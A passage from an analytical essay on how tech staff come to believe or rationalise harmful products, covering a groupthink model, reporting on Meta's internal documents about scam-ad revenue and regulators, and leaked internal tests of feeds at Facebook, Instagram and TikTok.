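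This is the best evidence here that insiders believed their own story, but it concerns house prices in general. The managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their choices about their own homes are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Lawsuits have turned up e-mails in which people who put together investments from such loans called them garbage. A banker could think both that house prices were safe and that a particular bundle of loans was garbage. Similarly, an engineer might happily let their own children use a feed while knowing that one change to its ranking formula did harm.

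The study also can't show that income caused the optimism. Even someone with no stake in housing might have missed the bubble, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. And people who were already confident about housing may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgages.

### How denial spreads through a company

Spiekermann points out in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people can maintain mistaken optimism much more easily when their peers share it than when everyone else doubts it. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modeled how such a shared mistake can take hold even if nobody puts pressure on anyone.

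The model assumes that people's expectations affect how they feel now. Suppose an engineer on a feed team sees a study suggesting that the feed will lead to ruinous lawsuits. Explaining the study away, rather than accepting it, makes the engineer's next few years more pleasant, but it also leads the engineer to keep building the feed, which adds to the eventual damage.

The engineer has little to dread in accepting the study if colleagues accept it too, because they will change course. If they explain it away, they will carry on, and the engineer's job and company shares will suffer whatever the engineer does. Accepting the study in that case means waiting years for a disaster that one person can't prevent, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. If the engineer also denies the study, the outlook gets worse for anyone on the team who still accepts it.

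In a simplified version of the model, the engineer denies the bad news when

s(G + kD) > C

G is the value of the good future that the engineer could keep believing in, and D is the harm to the engineer if all the colleagues deny the news. k is the share of colleagues who actually deny it. The weight s measures how much the engineer's present feelings depend on the future, and C is the eventual harm from the engineer's own denial.

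Suppose s is 0.5, G is 4, and the engineer loses L if the whole team carries on. The engineer's own work causes 40% of that loss and the colleagues' work causes 60%, so C is 0.4L and D is 0.6L.

| Total loss (L) | Gain from denial if colleagues accept the news | Gain from denial if colleagues deny it | Cost of denial | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | Denies it in either case |
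| 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Does the same as the colleagues |
| 25 | 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Accepts it in either case |

In the middle row, two identical teams could read the same study and settle on opposite beliefs. A penalty that raised the loss from 4 to 10 might not change the beliefs of a team already in denial. In this example, the loss has to exceed 20 before everyone accepts the study's findings.

Large companies are more prone to the problem because each person's work has less effect on the outcome. If the engineer's own work accounts for only 10% of the loss, the penalty for denial in the bottom row falls from 10 to 2.5, and the engineer goes back to following colleagues.

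Denial doesn't spread this way when colleagues' mistakes don't harm a person, for instance because the person can easily move to another job. D is then zero and the colleagues' beliefs make no difference. If their mistakes benefit the person, D is negative and denial limits itself. Someone whose colleagues work hard on a doomed but harmless project may benefit from their effort, and so has less reason to deny that the project is doomed.

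That exception matters for companies that depend on advertising revenue. Users bear much of the harm from a bad feed, while staff share in the revenue. As long as that lasts, an engineer benefits from colleagues' enthusiasm and can still recognize the harm. On this model, denial should become contagious only when staff stand to lose from lawsuits, a falling share price or public disgrace. Outside pressure could therefore turn some cynical employees into sincere believers, unless it is so strong that denial would do them more harm than good.

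In Bénabou's model, both realism and denial tend to spread downwards, because junior staff suffer more from a chief executive's mistakes than the chief executive does from theirs. The model also allows for useful optimism, since a confident team may work harder. Before any bad news arrives, a company may want people who will speak up. But once most of the staff have explained the news away, they have reason to silence a dissenter, who brings back the dread they had escaped.

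All this is theory. Cheng and colleagues mention Bénabou's work as one possible explanation for overconfidence in finance, but they didn't test whether the bankers had made one another optimistic.

### From students to engineers

Most of the laboratory subjects were students with a few dollars at stake, while an engineer at a large platform may have hundreds of thousands of dollars in company shares. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but the bankers had strong reason to be careful when buying their own homes and still bought when prices were at their peak.

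None of these studies tested engineers or the staff of AI companies. Moore's team chose cases for the auditors because the rules were unclear, whereas a well-designed A/B test of whether a feed makes people sleep less leaves engineers less room for interpretation. But much of the argument about feeds is over vaguer questions, such as whether time spent on an app is good for people. On those questions, the engineers' situation is more like the auditors'.

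Companies also employ people whose job is to disagree, including lawyers and safety researchers. The students had no one in that role. The exercise in which negotiators listed their own weaknesses suggests that organized disagreement can help a great deal. But the hired agents' views moved toward those of whomever they worked for, even when they were paid a flat fee. A safety researcher who reports to the head of the feed may likewise come to share that person's views.

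The experimenters also assigned each person's side at random, whereas people choose their employers. Someone who thinks feeds are harmful is less likely to join Meta and, having joined, more likely to leave. A company could therefore be full of sincere believers even if working there had changed nobody's mind. To separate the effect of the job from the effect of who joins and stays, researchers would need to question the same people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had quit.

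## Internal documents on advertising: Meta and fraudulent ads

Internal documents show more directly than experiments with students how managers behave when real revenue is at stake, because managers write them for one another while making the decisions. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles on how Meta handles scam advertisements. The reporters, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, had seen documents that Meta's finance, legal, public policy, engineering and safety staff wrote over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the articles, which include replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

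### The $16 billion estimate

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that included illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud alone earned Meta about $7 billion a year, or 4% of revenue. Users saw some 15 billion of these ads a day.

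Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because, he said, it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later worked out a lower one, but he declined to share it. In March 2026 David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told journalists that the 10% figure was misleading but also gave no other number, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

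Stone's objection is plausible. He says staff made the estimate to support planned spending on safety, and a team that wants a budget has some reason to estimate high. But in his published replies he disputed only the 10.1%, not the $7 billion.

### Which advertisers Meta bans

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate reaches 95%. If the software accurately gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent, all 1,000 can keep advertising even though about 800 of them are fraudsters. A 95% threshold makes sense if banning one honest business does as much damage as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. A small shop that finds its customers on Facebook could suffer badly from a mistaken ban. But Meta loses income from every ban, whether or not the advertiser is fraudulent, while users bear most of the losses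 from the fraud it misses.

Meta makes suspects below the threshold pay more to win an auction, and calls this a penalty bid. Suppose a suspect bids $5 a click, users have a 1% chance of clicking, and the penalty halves the bid's weight. The bid then counts as 2.5 cents per showing instead of 5. If the next advertiser's bid is worth 2 cents, the suspect still wins but pays $4 a click instead of $2. If the next bid is worth 3 cents, the suspect loses, and Meta earns 2.5 cents from the winner instead of the 3 cents the suspect would have paid without the penalty.

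Meta therefore earns more from some scam ads but shows fewer of them. Stone said the policy aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If those results are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that Meta designed the policy to profit from fraud.

Other rules favoured large customers. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Meta's policies also did not cover many scams. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams in 2024, staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies.

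The advertising system is designed to show people more of what they click on, so someone who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see others.

### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. If the 10.1% estimate still held, Meta earned about $9 billion from banned ads in that time, roughly 67 times the limit.

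Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge treated it as a constraint, urging colleagues to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails." The allowance also had to cover honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake.

The limit may have been looser than it looks, because when Meta removes an ad, another takes its place. If a scam ad would have earned 3 cents and its replacement earns 2.5, the removal costs Meta only half a cent. At that rate, the team could have removed $810 million worth of ads before Meta's net loss reached $135 million.

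In October 2024, executives had taken a broader plan to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposing a "moderate" approach that would concentrate on countries where regulators seemed about to act. After the meeting, they set targets for the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. The table applies these targets to Meta's actual revenue for 2024 and 2025, and to later revenue projected at 2025's growth rate of 22% a year.

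| | Share of revenue from banned ads | Meta's revenue (billions) | Revenue from banned ads (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, estimate | 10.1% | $164.5 | $16.6 |
| 2025, target | 7.3% | $201 | $14.7 |
| 2026, target | 6.0% | $245 | $14.7 |
| 2027, target | 5.8% | $299 | $17.4 |

Meta could therefore meet every target and still earn more from banned ads in 2027 than in 2024. The targets do show that managers wanted the share to fall, and other documents contain promises to cut scam ads by up to half in some markets. But staff also worried that a sudden drop in income from these ads would disrupt the company's financial projections.

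### Fines against income

In November 2024, staff wrote that scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or celebrity, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Elsewhere, staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which is less than eight weeks' revenue from these ads. According to the November document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

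A fine is better compared with the cost of complying than with income from risky ads, because no rule would eliminate all of that income. Many regulators want universal advertiser verification, which requires every advertiser to pass an identity check. Meta's staff estimated that introducing it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue lost from advertisers who would not or could not pass. Based on 2024 revenue, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion, bringing the first-year cost to as much as $9.9 billion. Under the compliance inequality from the economic models, a $1 billion fine would be far too small to change Meta's decision, even if it were certain to be imposed.

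Meta worried more about laws that would make it liable for its users' losses to scams. Staff calculated that such laws in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion. In 2025 Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of legal, financial and other risks.

### The China team

China's government blocks Facebook at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to people abroad. Those companies paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta staff calculated that about 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. At 2024 revenue, that reduction would remove about $1.8 billion a year in banned ads.

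Late in 2024 Meta asked the team to pause, citing an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, but reinstated it after finding that half of the new agencies' business broke Meta's rules. By mid-2025 the banned share had risen back to about 16%.

Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered anyone to disband it. On the social network Threads, Stone accused Reuters of "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts" (Fortune, 2025) and said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did, so his motive is unclear. But the team's results show that Meta could halve the problem within months.

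In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of the spending came through accounts with special protection. When software flagged one of their ads, Meta kept showing it until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The safety team proposed closing accounts that brought in only $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

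This is about as clear a case of calculation as documents can provide, because the colleague gave money as the reason, not doubt about the harm. Managers came closer to rationalization in February 2025, when they partly blamed the problem on unspecified "cultural factors" that they said made it acceptable in China to cheat foreigners. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta had hired to study the problem, partly blamed Meta's own conduct and policies, and found that TikTok was stricter.

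### Delay as a policy

Meta's staff called their approach to verification "reactive only". Meta would lobby against requirements to verify all advertisers and do so only where the law required it. Staff wrote a "playbook" under which Meta would offer the local regulator a voluntary scheme about a year before they expected a new rule, and ask for time to let the scheme work. After six months, Meta would require checks for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory for all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

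Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulators, and said that verification was "not a silver bullet". A voluntary scheme can also be a sensible trial. In October 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) announced that Meta would verify advertisers who met its "risk criteria", to comply with Thai guidelines. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a first step towards verifying all advertisers or a way to avoid doing so.

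Meta developed part of the playbook in Japan, where it feared in 2024 that the government would require verification. Staff noticed that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Staff listed the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They said they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they could go four days without finding any. A governing-party legislator praised the decline in fraudulent ads, and Japan did not impose the rule.

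Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion protected users, but if 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches find 500, deleting those 500 means the searches no longer find any scams while 95% of them continue. Meta later compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It is unknown whether the clean-up changed Japan's decision, and the ministry responsible declined to comment.

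In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped financial regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter". A Meta lobbyist wrote in July 2025 that skilful negotiation had removed stricter rules on verifying financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The lobbyist also described presenting a "united front" with Google. Google said it had joined of its own accord, and the Hong Kong regulators pointed out that they had no power to require verification. The lobbyist had reason to exaggerate successes to colleagues, and may have been taking credit for defeating a rule that these regulators could not have imposed.

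### Why Meta complied in Taiwan

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did too little to satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, told the company that each unverified scam ad would cost it $180,000.

Meta's staff estimated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke the rules on false advertising or banned products. That implies total advertising revenue there of about $1.9 billion. At $180,000 per ad, fines on about 10,600 ads would equal that revenue. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than failing to comply, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. The ministry fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

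Estimates of how well the rule worked differ. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which also requires verification, scam ads fell by at most 29%. The ministry counted only certain kinds of scam and was also using its own software to look for them, so its figures don't isolate the effect of verification. Meta measured the rule's immediate effect, which could have grown later.

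Meta had reason to comply in Taiwan both because the fine was large and because its auction showed the blocked ads to users in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff noticed that this also moved the harm to those countries. In the economic model, the fine (F) was large and the loss from complying (L) was small. Under a worldwide rule, Meta couldn't show the blocked ads elsewhere, so it would lose more by complying and might resist even if the fines were just as large.

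The same discovery led some staff to argue for verifying everyone. In November 2024 they suggested that Meta announce this as its own goal, which would let it "set our own definitions of verification" and negotiate better with lawmakers. Policy staff planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it, then cancelled it after the leadership changed its mind for unknown reasons. At least some of those who studied the problem evidently thought that accepting verification early would serve the company better than resisting it.

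### Google's earlier decision

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff saw that this was raising what regulators expected of the industry. Meta consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google, but thought the price of at least $20 per advertiser was too high, according to one document. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long, regardless of the price.

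Google also depends heavily on advertising, so high revenue dependence evidently does not force a firm to resist verification. Google may have expected to lose less than Meta, for instance if fewer of its customers were small or anonymous. Meta had another reason to resist, because it sells businesses a badge and customer support for up to $349.99 a month, and managers feared that fewer would pay if everyone had to be verified.

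Platforms' results against scam ads are harder to compare than their policies. After reading fraudsters' online forums, Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that advertising scams was easier on Meta than on Google. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compared Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024 with Meta's removal of 134 million in most of 2025. But a platform can remove more scam ads because it looks harder or because it has more of them, and Platformer noted that no platform publishes how common scams are. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* later announced that financial advertisers in more countries would have to show that their national regulator had authorized them.

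### A leak that one news agency saw

Leaks are selective, and Reuters alone chose what to quote from this one, so readers can't check whether the unquoted parts of a memo contained a better argument. Large companies also write down plans they never carry out, and the costs an employee notes may not be the reason for a decision. Reuters reported several decisions, including the cancelled announcement on verification, but could not explain them.

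The documents are probably genuine. In the replies that Reuters printed, Stone disputed what several of them meant but did not call any fake. Some of the evidence came from outside the documents. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. In November 2025 Horwitz bought ads that promised a return of 10% a week, using accounts from agencies that worked with Meta's Chinese partners. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's software offered to improve them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It required verification before Horwitz could aim them at Taiwan or Singapore.

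Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This is evidence of progress, but reports are an imperfect measure because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, staff found that Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

Meta has also warned investors that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue" and may do so materially in future, which fits the documents. But Agranovich told journalists that scams were bad for business because they undermine trust. Both can be true, since the ads bring in revenue immediately and the loss of trust may take years. A manager with a target for the next six months would therefore be influenced mainly by the revenue.

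### After the leak

Within weeks of the first article, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. In February 2026, two other senators introduced the SCAM Act, a bill that would make platforms take reasonable steps to verify advertisers. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, from the Virgin Islands Department of Justice, describes the suit as the first attempt by an attorney general to address scams on Meta's platforms. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, sued in May 2026, seeking restitution, damages and an order against unfair practices (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both suits rely on the Reuters articles, so they don't yet confirm the reporting independently, though discovery might if the cases get that far.

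Private plaintiffs have mostly lost. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over ads for share-price frauds that had cost investors nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The judge held that federal securities law barred the claims, a ruling that did not address whether Meta tolerated the ads. Meta has also relied on Section 230's protection for content that others supply, including in a suit over investment ads that showed real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

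In another case, users who lost money to fake ads argue that Meta broke promises in its terms of service. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported that Meta told the appeals court it never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. Meta could not have stopped every scam, but its staff had written that it could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks.

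Meta has still moved towards verification. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. They had brought in 55% in 2024. The company said the rest would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop, and that checks work best when they are based on risk. Ten per cent of Meta's ad revenue in 2025 was nearly $20 billion, which is a lot to come from businesses of that kind. The target is a share of revenue, so it can't be compared directly with Google's 90%, which is a share of advertisers. A few large customers can supply much of a platform's revenue, so Meta could reach its target with most of its advertisers still unverified.

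The plan resembles the gradual rollout on Meta's own terms that staff proposed in November 2024. Publicity and the threat of regulation may have led Meta to adopt it, or Meta may have intended to do so anyway. Meta also began to include data on scams in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), starting with the number of ads removed, which was 159 million in 2025. Meta estimates how common violent content is on Facebook, and a similar estimate for scams would be more useful than a count of removed ads.

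On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to properly assess the risk of scam ads or take effective measures against them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026) and can still contest them before any decision.

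If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta's staff had expected penalties of at most $1 billion. The maximum fine would also exceed their estimate of the first-year cost of verifying every advertiser in the world. The Commission could still impose a much smaller fine or none at all.

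## Internal tests and staff accounts of recommender systems

Feeds are harder to judge than scam advertisements, which hardly anyone defends in principle. Most people enjoy much of what they see in their feeds, and the same ranking formula can serve some users well and others badly. Companies can use A/B tests to estimate how much harm a safer feed would prevent and how much engagement they would lose.

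Outsiders know about a few of these tests. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the US securities regulator in 2021 (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Lawsuits have since revealed more. School districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google quote hundreds of internal documents and depositions in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Their lawyers chose the quotations to persuade a judge to let the cases go to trial. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the full record will show that the company made real changes to protect teenagers.

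### Comments and reshares

Facebook once showed friends' posts newest first. When it began ranking them, people spent 40% more time in the app each day, according to a Meta document that the districts quote.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that friends and family would discuss over news and viral videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had already started showing fewer viral videos, which it said had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

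Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions". According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on Haugen's documents, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. If the system predicts that a birthday photo will get 200 likes and five substantial comments, the photo scores 350 points. If it predicts that a post insulting immigrants will get 50 likes, 40 angry reactions and 15 substantial comments, that post scores 700 and beats the photo, even if all 15 comments condemn it.

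Some Facebook staff complained that a comment saying you hated a post could spread the post further. They also objected that an angry face by then counted as much as four likes, although Zuckerberg had suggested it as a way to show dislike. Data scientists reported that the ranking formula rewarded outrage in politics and news.

Safety staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts predicted to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an employee's notes from April 2020, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meant a material loss of interactions. Haugen told a Senate committee in October 2021 that Zuckerberg had put the interactions measure ahead of changes that would have significantly reduced misinformation and hate speech. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed.

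The Journal's documents also make the 2018 change look less like a sacrifice. Comments and reshares had been falling during 2017, and staff hoped to revive them. Facebook gave up some viewing time partly to protect a kind of engagement it valued more.

In one of the later corrections, in September 2020, Facebook stopped counting angry-face reactions altogether when ranking posts. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

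Outside academics and Meta researchers tested a more drastic change that autumn by removing reshares from some users' feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that these users saw much less content from untrustworthy sources and nearly 20% less political content, but also clicked and reacted less. Their political attitudes barely changed. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that neither this test nor a parallel one with a newest-first feed had a substantive effect on polarization.

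Haugen objected that the newest-first test came too late, because many users had already joined huge groups that would flood such a feed, and that it ran while Meta had its strictest election measures in force. The criticism is fair, since the experiment was short and the period unusual. Still, the results support Facebook's claim that its ranking was not quickly dividing the country. They don't support keeping the boost for reshares, because removing reshares reduced how much people saw from untrustworthy sources.

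### Engagement as a sign of value

Companies usually justify ranking for engagement by saying that people spend time on what they value, which is often true. Someone who opens Facebook on Friday would probably rather see a friend's wedding photos from Tuesday than a shop's latest post. Newest-first feeds also have faults, and Tech Policy Press pointed out that the leaked papers never treated one as a reasonable alternative.

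People can spend time in ways they regret. In 2020, Instagram's researchers wrote that teenagers complained bitterly about the order of the feed and that many would change it before anything else. The researchers also noted that the order kept teenagers on the app longer.

Regret can eventually hurt the company as well. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. People who are about to leave may describe an app more harshly, so the interference may not have caused the deletions. If it did, an A/B test lasting a few weeks would count the extra hours of use but miss most of the deletions.

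Meta could also have asked people what they thought of the posts they saw. One employee complained that the company never gave survey results the same weight as measures such as sessions (the number of times people open the app), and that Google used human ratings instead.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook surveyed users about whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower.

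In early tests, demoting objectionable posts meant that people saw fewer of them but also had fewer sessions, meaning they opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good apart from the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach." It then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. That left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

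A small change in how much a demotion lowers a post's score can make a large difference to the post's rank. If a post scores 10 and the next best scores 7, halving the first score drops that post to second place, but cutting it by a fifth leaves it at 8, still on top. A mild demotion may therefore change the order of very few posts.

The team's summary gave the fall in sessions as its reason for caution. Facebook also had a respectable reason, because users might describe an accurate report of a massacre as bad for the world. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no power to make decisions. Even so, the employees who ran the experiment had understood that they needed to avoid a fall in sessions.

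A few days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret ratings of news publishers. Established outlets such as CNN became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some staff asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of safety, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary. There is a case for a temporary change, since many people would object to Facebook permanently deciding which news outlets deserve an audience.

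Safety changes faced obstacles besides revenue. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, because it would have notified mostly people who shared right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped.

### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began testing a version of the app that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Users could still see the count on their own. Staff called the change Project Daisy and hoped it would make teenagers less anxious about their popularity and improve the company's reputation.

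*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper based on Haugen's documents, reports that Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% in the test, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. People saw about as many advertisements as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer. Instagram took in about $22 billion from advertising in 2020, so a 1% loss would be about $220 million a year. Facebook ran the test only in Australia, where the effect on revenue could not be distinguished from zero.

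The benefits were modest. Instagram users cared less about likes, and teenagers on both Instagram and Facebook noticed good effects on themselves and others. Older Facebook users worried no less than before, mostly because they had hardly worried to begin with. People found it harder to spot popular posts. According to the Wall Street Journal, staff told Zuckerberg in a slide that overall well-being had not changed.

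The research team tentatively recommended that Instagram launch the change in March 2020, but described the decision as "a judgment call". It advised Facebook against launching it. Instagram did not launch the change, and a later document listed two options, one of which was to block the launch for missing commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021 Instagram released a setting that let people hide the counts. It explained that some people had benefited from the change and others had found it annoying.

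That explanation matches the test results, and an optional setting lets each group have what it wants. But Instagram could have offered the same choice with the counts hidden by default. Most people don't change default settings, so this would have kept much more of the benefit of hiding the counts, and probably much more of the cost.

Facebook's decision depended on how it averaged the results. Teenagers made up only about 5% of its users. If a change improves their experience by 10 points and does nothing for anyone else, the average improvement is half a point, so the change looks pointless.

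### A week without Facebook

In late 2019, Meta planned a larger experiment, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. Meta would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. Staff thought this design was much better than the designs of outside studies.

In a pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported that Meta internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

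Stone told reporters that the method was flawed, according to MTV Lebanon. In later comments that Legal Reader published, Stone said that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Stone added that Meta had designed the pilot to find out whether it could overcome this effect, and that it could not.

The scientific objection is sound, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and no placebo can hide that from them. However, the objection shows only that expectation might explain the result. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, asked colleagues whether they could really attribute the whole effect to expectation. Another employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta could have recorded participants' expectations beforehand and checked whether the only people who improved were those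 who had expected quitting to help.

Other researchers found similar but small effects. Meta did not refuse all research of this kind. It cooperated with academics on an experiment in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. One paper from the experiment reported that giving up Facebook for the full six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation, compared with giving it up for only the first week. An effect that small would fit neither the claim that Facebook is harmless nor the more alarming accounts of it. These participants' expectations could have influenced the results too.

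Stopping the study looks worse alongside what Meta told senators. In December 2020 they asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. The pilot had not addressed exactly that question, so the answer may have been literally defensible. But Meta had surveyed teenagers in 2019, and many had blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. If Meta had wanted to inform the senators, it would have mentioned both the pilot and the survey.

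Meta was also selective about figures on "problematic use", which it defined as a loss of control combined with harm to, for example, sleep or relationships. A 2018 survey of 20,000 American users found severe problems in 3.1% and mild ones in 55%. Meta published 3.1% as an upper bound. A year later, using revised questions and surveying 42,000 people in several countries, its researchers estimated 12.5%, which the districts say Meta never disclosed. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, but the second made it much harder to defend 3.1% as an upper bound.

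Meta later argued in court that nobody could disprove its denials of addictiveness, because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was not persuaded that the denials depended on a formal diagnosis. Zuckerberg had agreed under oath that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

None of the surveys proves that feeds cause depression, and Meta was right to say so. But Meta stopped its best causal study, so it can't treat the lack of causal evidence as reassuring. Some staff saw this at the time. One worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

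### Time limits that hardly limit time

In March 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could easily bypass. TikTok's internal test of the limit became public when Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit with faulty redactions. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr reported in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) that the limit had cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%.

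TikTok launched the tool anyway. Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the first of three measures of success was whether media coverage improved public trust, and that none of the three was less time on the app. The lawsuit alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the tool only if it barely affected the company's core metrics.

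If every teenager had kept to 60 minutes, average use would have fallen by about 45% or more, so a limit that worked as described would have triggered the redesign. A large drop in use was the tool's stated purpose, not the kind of unexpected effect that an engineer might reasonably want to investigate.

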